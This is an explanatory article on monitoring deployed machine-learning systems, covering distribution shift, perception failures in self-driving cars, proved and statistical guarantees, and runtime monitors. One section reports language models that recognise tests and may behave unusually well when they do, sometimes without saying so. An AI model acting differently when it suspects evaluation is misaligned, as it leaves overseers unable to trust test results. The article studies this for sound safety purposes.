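# Monitoring AI systems before and after deployment: which properties carry over and how live feedback can update models

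## What changes when a trained model is put to use

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function whose internal numbers are set using examples, unlike ordinary software, which follows rules a programmer wrote. Developers collect inputs with known answers (such as street photographs with a box around every pedestrian), adjust the numbers until the model's outputs match those answers well, and test the model on other examples before releasing it. Deployment is the period after release when people use the model's outputs for real tasks, such as braking a car or prompting a radiologist to take a second look at a scan.

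The ground truth for an input is its right answer, whether or not anyone has recorded it. A label is a recorded answer that developers treat as ground truth, though it is sometimes wrong. Before release, developers choose the test inputs and have a label for each one, but in deployment they don't choose the inputs and have labels for almost none of them. Monitoring a deployed model means finding out whether it still works as well as it did in testing, despite these changes.

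### One camera image through a driving system

A self-driving car has to turn camera images into steering and braking many times a second. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design, in which separate modules each do part of the job. Software first cleans up the camera image, for instance by removing noise. A detector, usually a deep neural network, then outputs a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a score. The next step deletes any box that overlaps a higher-scoring one, which removes duplicates but occasionally also removes a real second pedestrian standing close behind the first. A tracker links boxes from successive images into one object with a position and a speed. The prediction module forecasts where each object will go over the next several seconds, the planner picks a path for the car, and the controller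 converts that path into steering, throttle and braking.

Any learned part of this chain can be wrong. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four detector errors: missing an object, reporting a ghost object, assigning the wrong class, and getting the size wrong. A tracker can lose an object or confuse two of them, and a predictor can forecast the wrong path for a pedestrian whom the detector located perfectly. As *Li-ViP3D++* (2026) points out, modules often pass along only a few descriptors, such as position and velocity, and errors accumulate from stage to stage. The planner then has no access to the blurred patch of image behind a doubtful box.

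A 2018 crash shows how an error in one part of a system can cause errors in the parts that depend on it. At night in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and as a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. The software could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. By default, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would travel along the neighbouring lane in the same direction as the car. Each reclassification also reset the tracker, as *Blind Spot* recounts, so the system never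 had enough history to show that she was moving into the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, the braking system could no longer avoid the collision within its design limits, and the design left the rest to a human operator, who was looking down. A test that checked only whether the detector found something at that spot would have counted the whole sequence as a success.

For the same reason, identifying which stage caused a failure takes some care. *MoDitector* (2025), a method for testing driving systems in simulation, checks whether the planner's path collides with the objects that earlier stages reported. If it checked against the objects actually present, it would attribute a collision to the planner even when the pedestrian was missing from the planner's input.

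These stages are less distinct in newer systems. Version 12 of Tesla's driver-assistance software, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain with a single neural network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has also moved to fewer and larger models, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), but it has kept some components separate. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one component fuses camera, lidar (laser ranging) and radar data, and another predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car. The system still produces explicit objects at intermediate steps, and a separate onboard layer checks the proposed paths. Explicit objects matter for monitoring because an engineer can compare a box marked "pedestrian" with a label, whereas a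 network that goes straight from pixels to a steering angle may provide only the angle to check.

### What a test score covers

Developers usually divide their labelled data into three non-overlapping sets. They fit the model's internal numbers on the training set and use the validation set to choose among versions and settings. They hold back the test set until the end because a model can memorise its training examples, and because the best validation score among fifty versions is partly due to luck. For safety-critical systems, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) also calls for independent testers.

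The test gives evidence for a property, which is a statement about the model that can be true or false, such as "recall on pedestrians is at least 99%". (Recall is the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds.) Let p(x, y) be how often an input x occurs with ground truth y. A test score estimates the model's average performance when these pairs occur as often as they do in the test data. It also estimates performance in deployment if p(x, y) is the same there. Developers often just assume that it is, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption.

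Suppose a detector finds 99% of pedestrians by day and 90% at night, and one in ten pedestrians in the test set appears at night. Its test recall is 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 90% = 98.1%, which is accurate for that mix of day and night. If the same model is then used in a taxi fleet that meets half its pedestrians after dark, recall falls to 94.5%, and the share of missed pedestrians nearly triples, from 1.9% to 5.5%.

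### Three ways the data can change

The taxi fleet has encountered distribution shift, which means the data a model receives in use differs from the data it was trained and tested on. The kinds of shift differ in which part of the joint distribution p(x, y) changes.

In the first kind, covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the right answer for any given input, described by p(y|x), does not. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then works at night. The causes they list include fog and rain heavier than the designers planned for, a blurred camera, and a car built for US roads but imported to Britain. The imported car has left its operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which a system is designed to work.

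Tesla's camera-only driver-assistance system, FSD, has already been involved in crashes in poor visibility. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a summary from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, covers these crashes and FSD's built-in check for degraded camera views. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the check either failed to detect conditions such as glare and airborne obscurants or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In several, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In a follow-up request to Tesla, NHTSA described glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common. The summary doesn't include how much glare was in Tesla's training data, so the crashes are firm evidence that the camera input was degraded but weaker evidence that it differed from the training data.

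In label shift, the second kind, the frequency of each class, p(y), changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes two hospitals with different disease rates and identical symptoms. For example, a model that reads scans might flag 90% of diseased patients and wrongly flag 5% of healthy ones. Two-thirds of its flags would be correct at a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, but only about 15% would be correct where 1% have it. A doctor at the second hospital would soon learn to ignore the model, even though both of its error rates are the same as at the first.

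In concept shift, the third kind, p(y|x) changes but p(x) does not, so the same input can have a different correct output. Suppose a driving company labels a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, then changes its rules to label that person as a pedestrian. The street scenes are the same as before, but some outputs that used to be correct are now errors.

Real shifts don't fit these categories neatly. New imaging equipment can change how the same disease looks on a scan, which changes p(x|y) while disease rates stay fixed, and *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* also warns that several changes can occur together. The distinctions are still useful because the type of shift affects which corrections are possible. Changes in the inputs or in class frequencies often allow a partial correction, as *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) argues, because something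 else has stayed fixed. The 94.5% above comes from such a correction, which reweights the day and night test results and needs no new labels. Under concept shift, the old labels are out of date, so reweighting them will not help.

### Missing, late and partial answers

Ideally, a monitor would compare the model's outputs with ground truth to tell which shift has happened and whether it has done any harm. Monitors for ordinary software can often do the equivalent by reading the system's actual state and checking it against a rule. But a camera system has no record of whether a pedestrian is really there. Cheng and colleagues conclude that none of the four detector errors can be detected directly at run time. Monitors therefore have to rely on indirect evidence: disagreement with another sensor, a violation of physics, an object that vanishes between frames, or an unusual pattern inside the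 network.

Sometimes the correct answer arrives late, as when a biopsy settles what a scan showed weeks after the model's output. It may also arrive for only some cases, and those are rarely a representative sample. If doctors order biopsies mainly for patients whom the model flagged, the hospital will learn a lot about false alarms and little about missed tumours. If a driving system fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, the error may never be recorded. Even crashes can go uncounted. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the regulator believes this could have led to under-reporting.

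When labels are unavailable, engineers usually monitor stand-ins for a model's performance. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, reports that they use changes in the inputs and in the model's predictions. These can be measured without labels, but they track performance only loosely. If a fleet moves to a city with different architecture, its images may change a lot while its error rate hardly changes. A pure concept shift changes neither the inputs nor the outputs of a fixed model, so this kind of monitoring will not detect the resulting errors.

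### Milliseconds, weeks and months

How much evidence is available depends on how long one can wait for it, and so monitoring and repair happen on three time scales.

The shortest timescale is milliseconds. A runtime monitor judges each input or output while the system runs and can trigger a fallback, a safer action such as slowing down or asking a person to take over. Cheng and colleagues use a perception system that processes ten images a second as a realistic example. At 45 miles an hour, the Tempe car's speed as it approached, a car travels about two metres between images. It therefore travels about ten metres before a monitor that needs five images can raise an alarm, and no label will arrive in that time.

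Labels for a sample of inputs can arrive over days to weeks, which makes it possible to track performance by estimating the deployed model's error rate over many inputs and raising an alarm when it rises. Detecting a change takes time partly because the number of errors in a sample varies by chance. If a detector misses 1% of pedestrians, a sample of 1,000 labelled pedestrians will contain ten misses on average, but chance alone can produce anywhere from about four to sixteen. If the miss rate doubled, the count could still fall within that range, so the change might go unnoticed for a while.

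Changing the model takes longer still, typically weeks to months. At Waymo, an automated critic flags poor driving in the company's road data, developers generate better alternatives as training material, and the retrained system goes through simulation and a safety review before it reaches the cars. The automated step is fast, and Waymo says the critic examines millions of road miles a week. Other steps can be slow. One fatal crash in the FSD investigation happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to the regulator the following June and began work on an update to its visibility check the day after the report. In March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents.

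### The state of the practice, according to NIST

The broadest recent survey of monitoring practice comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), as its document AI 800-4. In it Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, define "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, continuous or not. The definition covers the system and the components it interacts with directly, and leaves out wider matters such as economic trends. Within it they distinguish six categories:

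| Category | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended |
| Operational | Whether the infrastructure gives consistent service |
| Human factors | Whether outputs are of high quality and transparent to people |
| Security | Where the system is open to attack and misuse |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and guidelines |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing |

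A detector that begins to miss pedestrians at night falls under functionality.

The categories came from a review of 87 papers and three online workshops in April and May 2025. (NIST reports total attendance of over 250, but its figures for the individual workshops add up to 216.) Two reviewers sorted participants' comments using notes, because nobody recorded the sessions. The document is therefore a careful collection of expert opinion and contains no trials of monitoring methods. It focuses on generative AI, which produces content such as text or images, although Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning.

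The main finding from the NIST workshops and papers is that best practices, validated methods and even common terms are still "nascent". Terms for shift, for example, are used inconsistently. Hodge and colleagues illustrate label shift with the arrival of an entirely new class, while Naveed and colleagues use "label drift" for a change in the model's predictions rather than in the correct answers. On functionality, the workshops and papers raised the same obstacles that perception engineers face, chiefly missing ground truth and the difficulty of detecting drift. Participants seemed less troubled by what to measure than by how to measure it. They had not settled how often to monitor, or which pre-release measurements can carry over into use and which need to change.

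## Which properties established before release still hold in use

Whether a property carries over into use depends largely on how it is defined. A timer in the car can check, for every image, whether the pedestrian detector responds within 50 milliseconds. Checking that the detector's recall is at least 99% requires someone to find out where the pedestrians really were, because recall also depends on the pedestrians it missed.

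### What a check in use requires

Measuring accuracy, recall and calibration requires labels. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so about 80% of the boxes with a score of 80% should be correct. Checking for equal error rates across groups of people requires both labels and a record of who belongs to which group. Labels are hard to replace for camera systems. Cheng, Gulati and Yan point out in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019) that it is very hard to write down from first principles what a correct output would be, so the labelled data serve as the specification.

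Other properties can be checked without labels. To check whether new inputs resemble the training data, an engineer needs only a reference sample of that data. Checking that an output lies in a permitted range, or that slight noise in the image leaves it unchanged, requires only the input and the model. Checking that objects do not vanish between frames requires only a sequence of outputs. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a method that follows each detected object with a tracker and treats a gap in the track as a possible missed detection. Measuring latency and confirming that the weights (the model's internal numbers) are unchanged involve only the software.

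| Property | A check in use needs | Does it carry over? | On what assumption? | What to monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, recall | Labels | As an estimate | Inputs and right answers occur as often as in the test data | Changes in the inputs; errors in a small labelled sample |
| Calibration | Labels | As an estimate, and a fragile one | The same | Changes in the scores; a small labelled sample |
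| Equal error rates across groups | Labels and group membership | As an estimate for each group | Each group's data stay the same | Each group's share of inputs and of positive outputs |
| Refusal of harmful requests (language models) | A judgement on each reply | As an estimate | Requests stay the same, and the model does not treat tests differently | A sample of real conversations |
| Similarity to training data | A reference sample | No, because it concerns the new inputs | None | Distance from the reference sample |
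| Output within a range | Input and model | Yes, with a proof | The input lies in the set that the proof covers | The output itself |
| Stability under small changes | Input and model | Yes, with a proof | The same | Outputs on slightly altered copies of the input |
| Objects do not vanish between frames | A sequence of outputs | As an estimate | Scenes, speeds and frame rate resemble the test | Gaps in tracks |
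| Latency | The software | Yes | Same hardware and load | A timer |
| Unchanged weights | The software | Yes | Nobody replaces or corrupts the file | A checksum |

### Proved properties

A proof about a model f usually shows that, for every input x in a set D_in, the output f(x) lies in a set D_out of acceptable outputs. For example, D_in might contain every image that differs from a given photograph by at most two brightness levels per pixel, and D_out every output with a box around the pedestrian in that photograph.

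This statement does not involve the frequencies p(x, y), so a fleet can move to a new city or start driving at night and the proof still holds for every input in D_in, as long as the weights stay the same. The proof does not cover inputs outside D_in. Monitoring therefore has to check whether each input is in D_in, which requires no labels.

The value of such a proof depends on the choice of D_in. If D_in contains every possible image, any new image belongs to it, but few interesting properties hold for all images. One that can is a steering angle that never exceeds 30 degrees, but a programmer can guarantee that with a line of code that caps the angle. Engineers can prove stronger properties for small neighbourhoods around photographs, but a new image from the road will almost never fall inside one. They would like to use the set of "all images of streets with pedestrians", but it has no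 definition that a computer can check. Proof methods also scale only to networks of modest size, as Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues note in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023).

One study leaves the neural network out of its safety proof. It examined an experimental system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A 24-layer network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its angle to it, and a controller then steers left, right or straight on. The system is safe if the aircraft never strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

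The method, assume-guarantee reasoning, involves proving that the controller and the aircraft stay safe if the network's estimates satisfy an assumption A. Proving that the camera and network always satisfy A is infeasible, so a monitor checks A while the aircraft moves. Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the weakest possible A, the one that rules out the fewest sequences of estimates, and allow for estimates that are arbitrarily wrong. The estimates are the controller's inputs, so A plays the same role for the controller as D_in does for a network.

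In the simplest version, the aircraft's position and heading are each left, middle or right. Suppose the aircraft starts in the middle, pointing straight ahead, and the network wrongly places it on the left. The controller steers right, which puts the aircraft on the right, pointing right. Another right turn would exceed the permitted angle and going straight would take it off the taxiway, so only a left turn is safe. The monitor cannot observe the true position but can infer it from the earlier estimates, because these determine how the controller steered. It accepts any estimate that makes the controller turn left and aborts on the rest. Three of the nine possible estimates pass, although only one is accurate, so the monitor tolerates harmless errors. The monitor has seven states, compared with 99 in the model of the controller and aircraft.

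This guarantee holds for any camera, weather or network because the proof does not involve images. It depends on a coarse model of how the aircraft moves, and on an abort being safe, which is more plausible on a taxiway than in the air. The monitor also reduces availability somewhat. The estimate of how often it would abort uses a method from a companion study, *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), which replaces the camera and network with a table of how often the network confuses one state with another. The probability of an abort approached 1 as runs got longer, though more slowly for the more accurate of two networks. The table came from 11,108 images, so the accuracy of the estimated abort rate, unlike the safety guarantee, depends on how representative those images are.

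Checking conditions in use can also replace a proof that would be too large to finish beforehand. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) starts from a certificate, a function that gives every state of a system a number. The number is zero or more for starting states and negative for unsafe ones, and the system's motion can never take it from zero or more to negative. Validating this over the whole state space takes a grid that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. At ten points per dimension, a six-dimensional system needs a million points, while a single path needs about ten. The paper's monitor checks only the region that the system could reach in the next moments. Its verdict is sound if that region contains every state the system could reach in that time and each check finishes before the next observation.

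Perception in traffic has no such compact model. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend written contracts between the components of these systems. A contract states what a component assumes, such as sensor quality and the ODD, and what its outputs should satisfy, such as consistency over time. If an assumption fails, the component should report a degraded status instead of passing on a doubtful bounding box. They acknowledge that such a contract documents the conditions and is not itself a formal guarantee.

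### Statistical properties

A test score supports a weaker kind of guarantee. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far a sample's error rate is likely to be from the true one. For n independent test cases, with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

The detector in the taxi example missed 1.9% of pedestrians in its test. If the test included 10,000 pedestrians and δ is 5%, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so the true miss rate is at most 3.1% with 95% confidence. That bound was correct for the test's mix of day and night, but once half of the fleet's pedestrians appear at night, the miss rate is 5.5%. A larger test with the same mix would not have helped, because even a million pedestrians would only tighten the bound to 2.0%.

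A general correction for shift is very pessimistic. The error rate can rise by at most the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. The share of night-time pedestrians rose by 40 points, so the bound rises from 3.1% to 43%. The much lower figure of 5.5% was available only because the developers had separate results for day and night.

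Independence is also a strong assumption for video, since a hundred images of one person are hardly a hundred separate cases. If the test data came from 200 drives, a cautious engineer would treat each drive's miss rate as a single observation, which would widen the margin from 1.2 to 8.7 percentage points.

Conformal prediction turns a model's output into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. For this guarantee to hold in use, cases from the test and from use need only be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. With 999 labelled test cases, for example, the method scores how badly the model's output fits the right answer in each and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. For a new input, it reports every answer whose score is no larger than the 900th. If the new case is exchangeable with the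 others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order, so the set contains the right answer at least 90% of the time.

That 90% is an average, like the recall figure. It could combine 92% by day and 72% at night if a tenth of the cases are at night, and it would fall to 82% if half of them were. A monitor that compares inputs can find evidence that exchangeability has failed, but it cannot confirm that exchangeability still holds because it would miss a pure concept shift.

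### Why unlabelled inputs do not reveal accuracy

Suppose two detectors, A and B, give identical, correct outputs on every test image. In a new city, both are right on 90% of the images but they disagree on the rest, which show people on a new kind of scooter. A outputs "pedestrian" and B outputs "cyclist". If the right answer is "pedestrian", A is 100% accurate and B is 90% accurate. If it is "cyclist", the figures swap. The unlabelled images and the outputs are the same in both cases, so any method that estimates A's accuracy from them must give the same number in both and be wrong in at least one.

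In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general limit on estimating accuracy without labels. Even someone who knew everything about the old data and the new inputs could not determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new data, unless assumptions about the shift left only one possible p(y|x), the probability of each label given the input. Estimating accuracy is therefore as hard as finding the best possible model, because anyone who could score every model without labels could pick the best one.

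Knowing that the shift is of a simple kind may not be enough either, because the same flag rate can go with different error rates under different kinds of shift. The earlier scan-reading model, which flags 90% of diseased patients and 5% of healthy ones, flags 13.5% of scans at the hospital where 10% of patients have the disease. Suppose it flags 30% at a new hospital, and that flagged scans otherwise all look alike, as do unflagged ones. Under label shift, a larger share of the new hospital's patients have the disease (about 29%), and the model is wrong on 6.5% of scans. Under covariate shift, the hospital sees more scans of the type that the model flags, but each type is as likely to mean disease as before, and the model is wrong on 10.8% of scans.

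Methods that estimate accuracy without labels therefore all depend on some assumption about the shift, even if it is unstated. Garg and colleagues propose a method that estimates accuracy from how often the model's confidence exceeds a threshold. In their experiments, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but they note that it must fail on some shifts.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour in use

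Pairs like A and B are common. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with equally good test scores. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed, a number that determines arbitrary choices such as the starting weights. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones.

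The same thing happened to calibration in their medical examples. They trained ten copies of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. Two of the copies were calibrated almost identically on the four camera types in the training data but markedly differently on a fifth, and a hospital using that fifth type could have received either copy.

Later work found large differences even without a shift. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of a model for each of 20 combinations of medical dataset and network design. Statistical tests could distinguish only two of these 1,000 models from the best in their group. Yet the share of samples whose diagnosis depended on the seed ranged from 1.2%, for one network on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound. The tests distinguished so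 few models partly because they were not very sensitive; accuracy differed by up to 16% within one group. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also reports close accuracies among 100 models for each source of randomness, and warns that such models may still behave differently.

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), by contrast, proves that good models stay relatively good under a small covariate shift. If the KL divergence between the old and new data (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) is at most ε²/8, a model within ε/2 of the best before the shift is within ε of the best after it. But the shift has to be very small. If ε is four percentage points, the taxi fleet's share of night-time pedestrians could rise from 10% to only about 10.6%. The theorem also compares models only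 with one another, so they could all get worse together.

Underspecification suggests a check that needs no labels: run several copies of a model and see where they disagree. A few copies may be enough, since *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) finds that a small, varied set of models gives a good estimate of how far predictions depend on the choice of model. Before release, developers can look for inputs that separate two candidate models, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) formalises the smallest stress test that does so. However, Lockfisch and colleagues found samples that the copies consistently misclassified, and a disagreement check would miss those errors.

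### Language models that recognise tests

A property measured in a language model before release may also fail to carry over because test conversations often contain clues that they are tests, and the model's behaviour can depend on those clues. Adding more test conversations does not solve this if they contain the same clues.

Models can distinguish tests from real use fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. The models' AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a random real one, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model in each closed-source family did best. These results depend somewhat on the choice of transcripts, since about 11% of the variation in scores for real-use transcripts came from which model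 had written them. A 2025 study by Needham and colleagues had found an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports compatible results from a simple classifier that used a model's internal activity to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models studied.

Whether a model recognises a test matters for monitoring only if recognition changes its behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted in Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model "would generally behave unusually well" after recognising a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not rule out that this partly explained the model's low deception rates. According to Li and colleagues,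 altering the internal signals linked to test awareness changed safety-relevant behaviour in several experiments, which is stronger evidence because it is causal.

However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. That finding covers only awareness that models state, so it could miss part of the effect. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always state it.

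Disguising tests better can remove only some of the clues that a model is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many tests involve high-stakes tasks that models are probably not yet used for, so the task itself gives a model reason to suspect a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports at least one case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. For a property such as refusing harmful requests, a sample of real conversations therefore provides evidence that testing may be unable to provide.

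### The case for and against monitoring, property by property

The case for monitoring is that every pre-release result holds only under certain conditions, and somebody has to check that those conditions still apply. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) treats any claim about a robot or vehicle as limited to a particular configuration, task and environment, and warns against assuming that the evidence still holds after a material change. The objections are that monitoring costs money and takes staff time, false alarms wear people out, and a proxy can look normal while the system does harm. Rao and colleagues add that monitoring can intrude on users' privacy. These objections are stronger for some properties than for others.

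A timer can check latency during use, and a checksum can confirm that the weights have not changed. Both checks need almost no computation and rarely raise false alarms. But they are poor proxies for safety, because a detector can respond on time with the correct weights and still miss every pedestrian.

An output range takes just as little computation to check. Stability takes more, because the model has to run again on each altered copy of an image, and a stable output can still be wrong. With a proved property, the main drawback is false alarms. The TaxiNet monitor will eventually stop almost any aircraft that taxis for long enough, sometimes when the aircraft was in no danger.

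Consistency between frames is more worthwhile to monitor. In the Tempe crash, the system's classification of the woman changed repeatedly over several seconds, and a check on the sequence of outputs could have raised an alarm without any labels. This check can raise false alarms too, for example when a pedestrian disappears behind a parked van. It also can't flag a person the detector never finds, because there is no track to check for interruptions.

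The objections are strongest for similarity to the training data. A car that processes ten images a second processes 36,000 an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags one image in a thousand would raise 36 false alarms an hour. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but also miss more of the inputs that matter. This tradeoff is a reason not to make the car brake on every unusual image. It matters less when engineers count unusual images across a fleet, where they can use a rise to decide which data to label.

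The main objection to tracking recall, calibration and equal error rates is the number of labels required. Labels measure the harm directly, so the proxy problem mostly disappears. But by Hoeffding's bound, a margin of 1.2 points requires 10,000 independent labelled pedestrians, and engineers need a new sample after each shift. Comparing five groups of people at that precision would take 50,000. Tracking these properties continuously requires methods that use far fewer labels.

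## Monitors that judge each input while the system runs

Labels come too late for a moving car or aircraft, so a runtime monitor has to accept or reject each input without them. Separate research communities developed these monitors, using overlapping terms. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into three types.

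An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the system is operating in the conditions its designers intended. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. An out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor looks for signs that the particular model is unreliable on that input.

For a pedestrian detector intended for dry daylight, heavy fog is outside the ODD. A person in a carnival costume on a sunny street is inside the ODD, but is OOD if the training photographs showed nothing similar. The detector may also miss someone in an ordinary coat in good light, for no identifiable reason. That image is inside the ODD and resembles the training data, but it is outside the model's scope.

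Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

D_f = {x : f(x) = the ground truth for x}

Two models trained on the same data usually have different scopes. Computing D_f for new inputs requires their ground truth, so every OMS monitor can only approximate D_f.

Researchers disagree about what counts as OOD monitoring. Many use the term for any comparison with training data, including comparisons of a network's internal values. Dario and colleagues classify comparisons of internal values as OMS monitoring, because an unusual internal value can come from an unusual input or from the model processing an ordinary input incorrectly.

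### Rules on operating conditions and brightness

The simplest monitors compare measurements with fixed limits. Dario and colleagues built one for a system that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The monitor checks six readings. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, at most 4 degrees to either side of the approach path, and rolled by at most 10 degrees. If any reading is out of range, the monitor rejects the image before the detector runs.

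Engineers can verify such rules the way they verify ordinary software, but the rules cover only what somebody measures. The landing system's ODD also requires clear daylight without fog or rain. The dataset had no weather records, so the monitor could not check for fog or rain.

To set limits on image brightness, developers compute the brightness of every training image, fit a curve to the results, and cut off the extremes, such as the darkest and brightest 1%. In use, the monitor rejects any image outside the remaining range. Dario and colleagues apply the same procedure to colour saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are). With 1% cut from each end, the four rules can together reject up to 8% of ordinary training images. They can also miss an unfamiliar object in a photograph with normal brightness and colour.

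Developers can also learn the rules from a model's recorded mistakes. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (Salvi, Weiss and Trapp, 2025) does this for a driving detector, using weather, street type, time of day, and image properties such as brightness and contrast. One rule excludes city streets on clear nights when the image is about as dark and low in contrast as a stored example. An engineer can read this rule and write it into the ODD.

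### Distances in feature space

A neural network converts an image into a long list of numbers, its features, and images of similar scenes tend to get similar features. To use this for monitoring, developers run a set of reference images through a network and store their feature vectors z₁, …, zₙ. For a new image with features z, the monitor computes the distance to the nearest reference and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold ε:

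δ(z) = min over i of ‖z − zᵢ‖, with an alarm if δ(z) > ε

*Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula with references that show one chosen situation. In its example, the references show a robot's gripper before it has grasped an object. The distances for four successive images are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the threshold is 0.409, so the alarm comes at the fourth image, when the gripper has grasped the object. The same calculation can monitor for unfamiliar inputs if the references are training images.

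Plain distance treats every feature alike, although some vary much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

D(z) = min over classes c of √((z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c))

μ_c is the average feature vector of class c in the training data, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary together within a class. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 counts as 5 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second.

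Either distance works only if the network gives different features to the situations that matter. Kapoor and colleagues tested their monitor on five recordings of real robots doing tasks with several phases. It identified the order of the phases correctly in four recordings and failed in the fifth, where the phases had overlapping features.

### Stored activation patterns

In many networks, each neuron outputs either zero or a positive number, so it is either off or on. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, used these on/off patterns to build a monitor. After training, they ran the training images through the network again and recorded which neurons in a late layer were on for each image the network classified correctly. They stored these patterns separately for each class. In use, the monitor checks whether a new image's pattern is among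 those stored for the class the network chose, and raises an alarm if it is not.

Requiring an exact match causes too many alarms, so the monitor also accepts patterns that differ from a stored one in at most γ neurons. For example, if the stored pattern is 001 and γ = 1, the monitor accepts 001, 101, 011 and 000.

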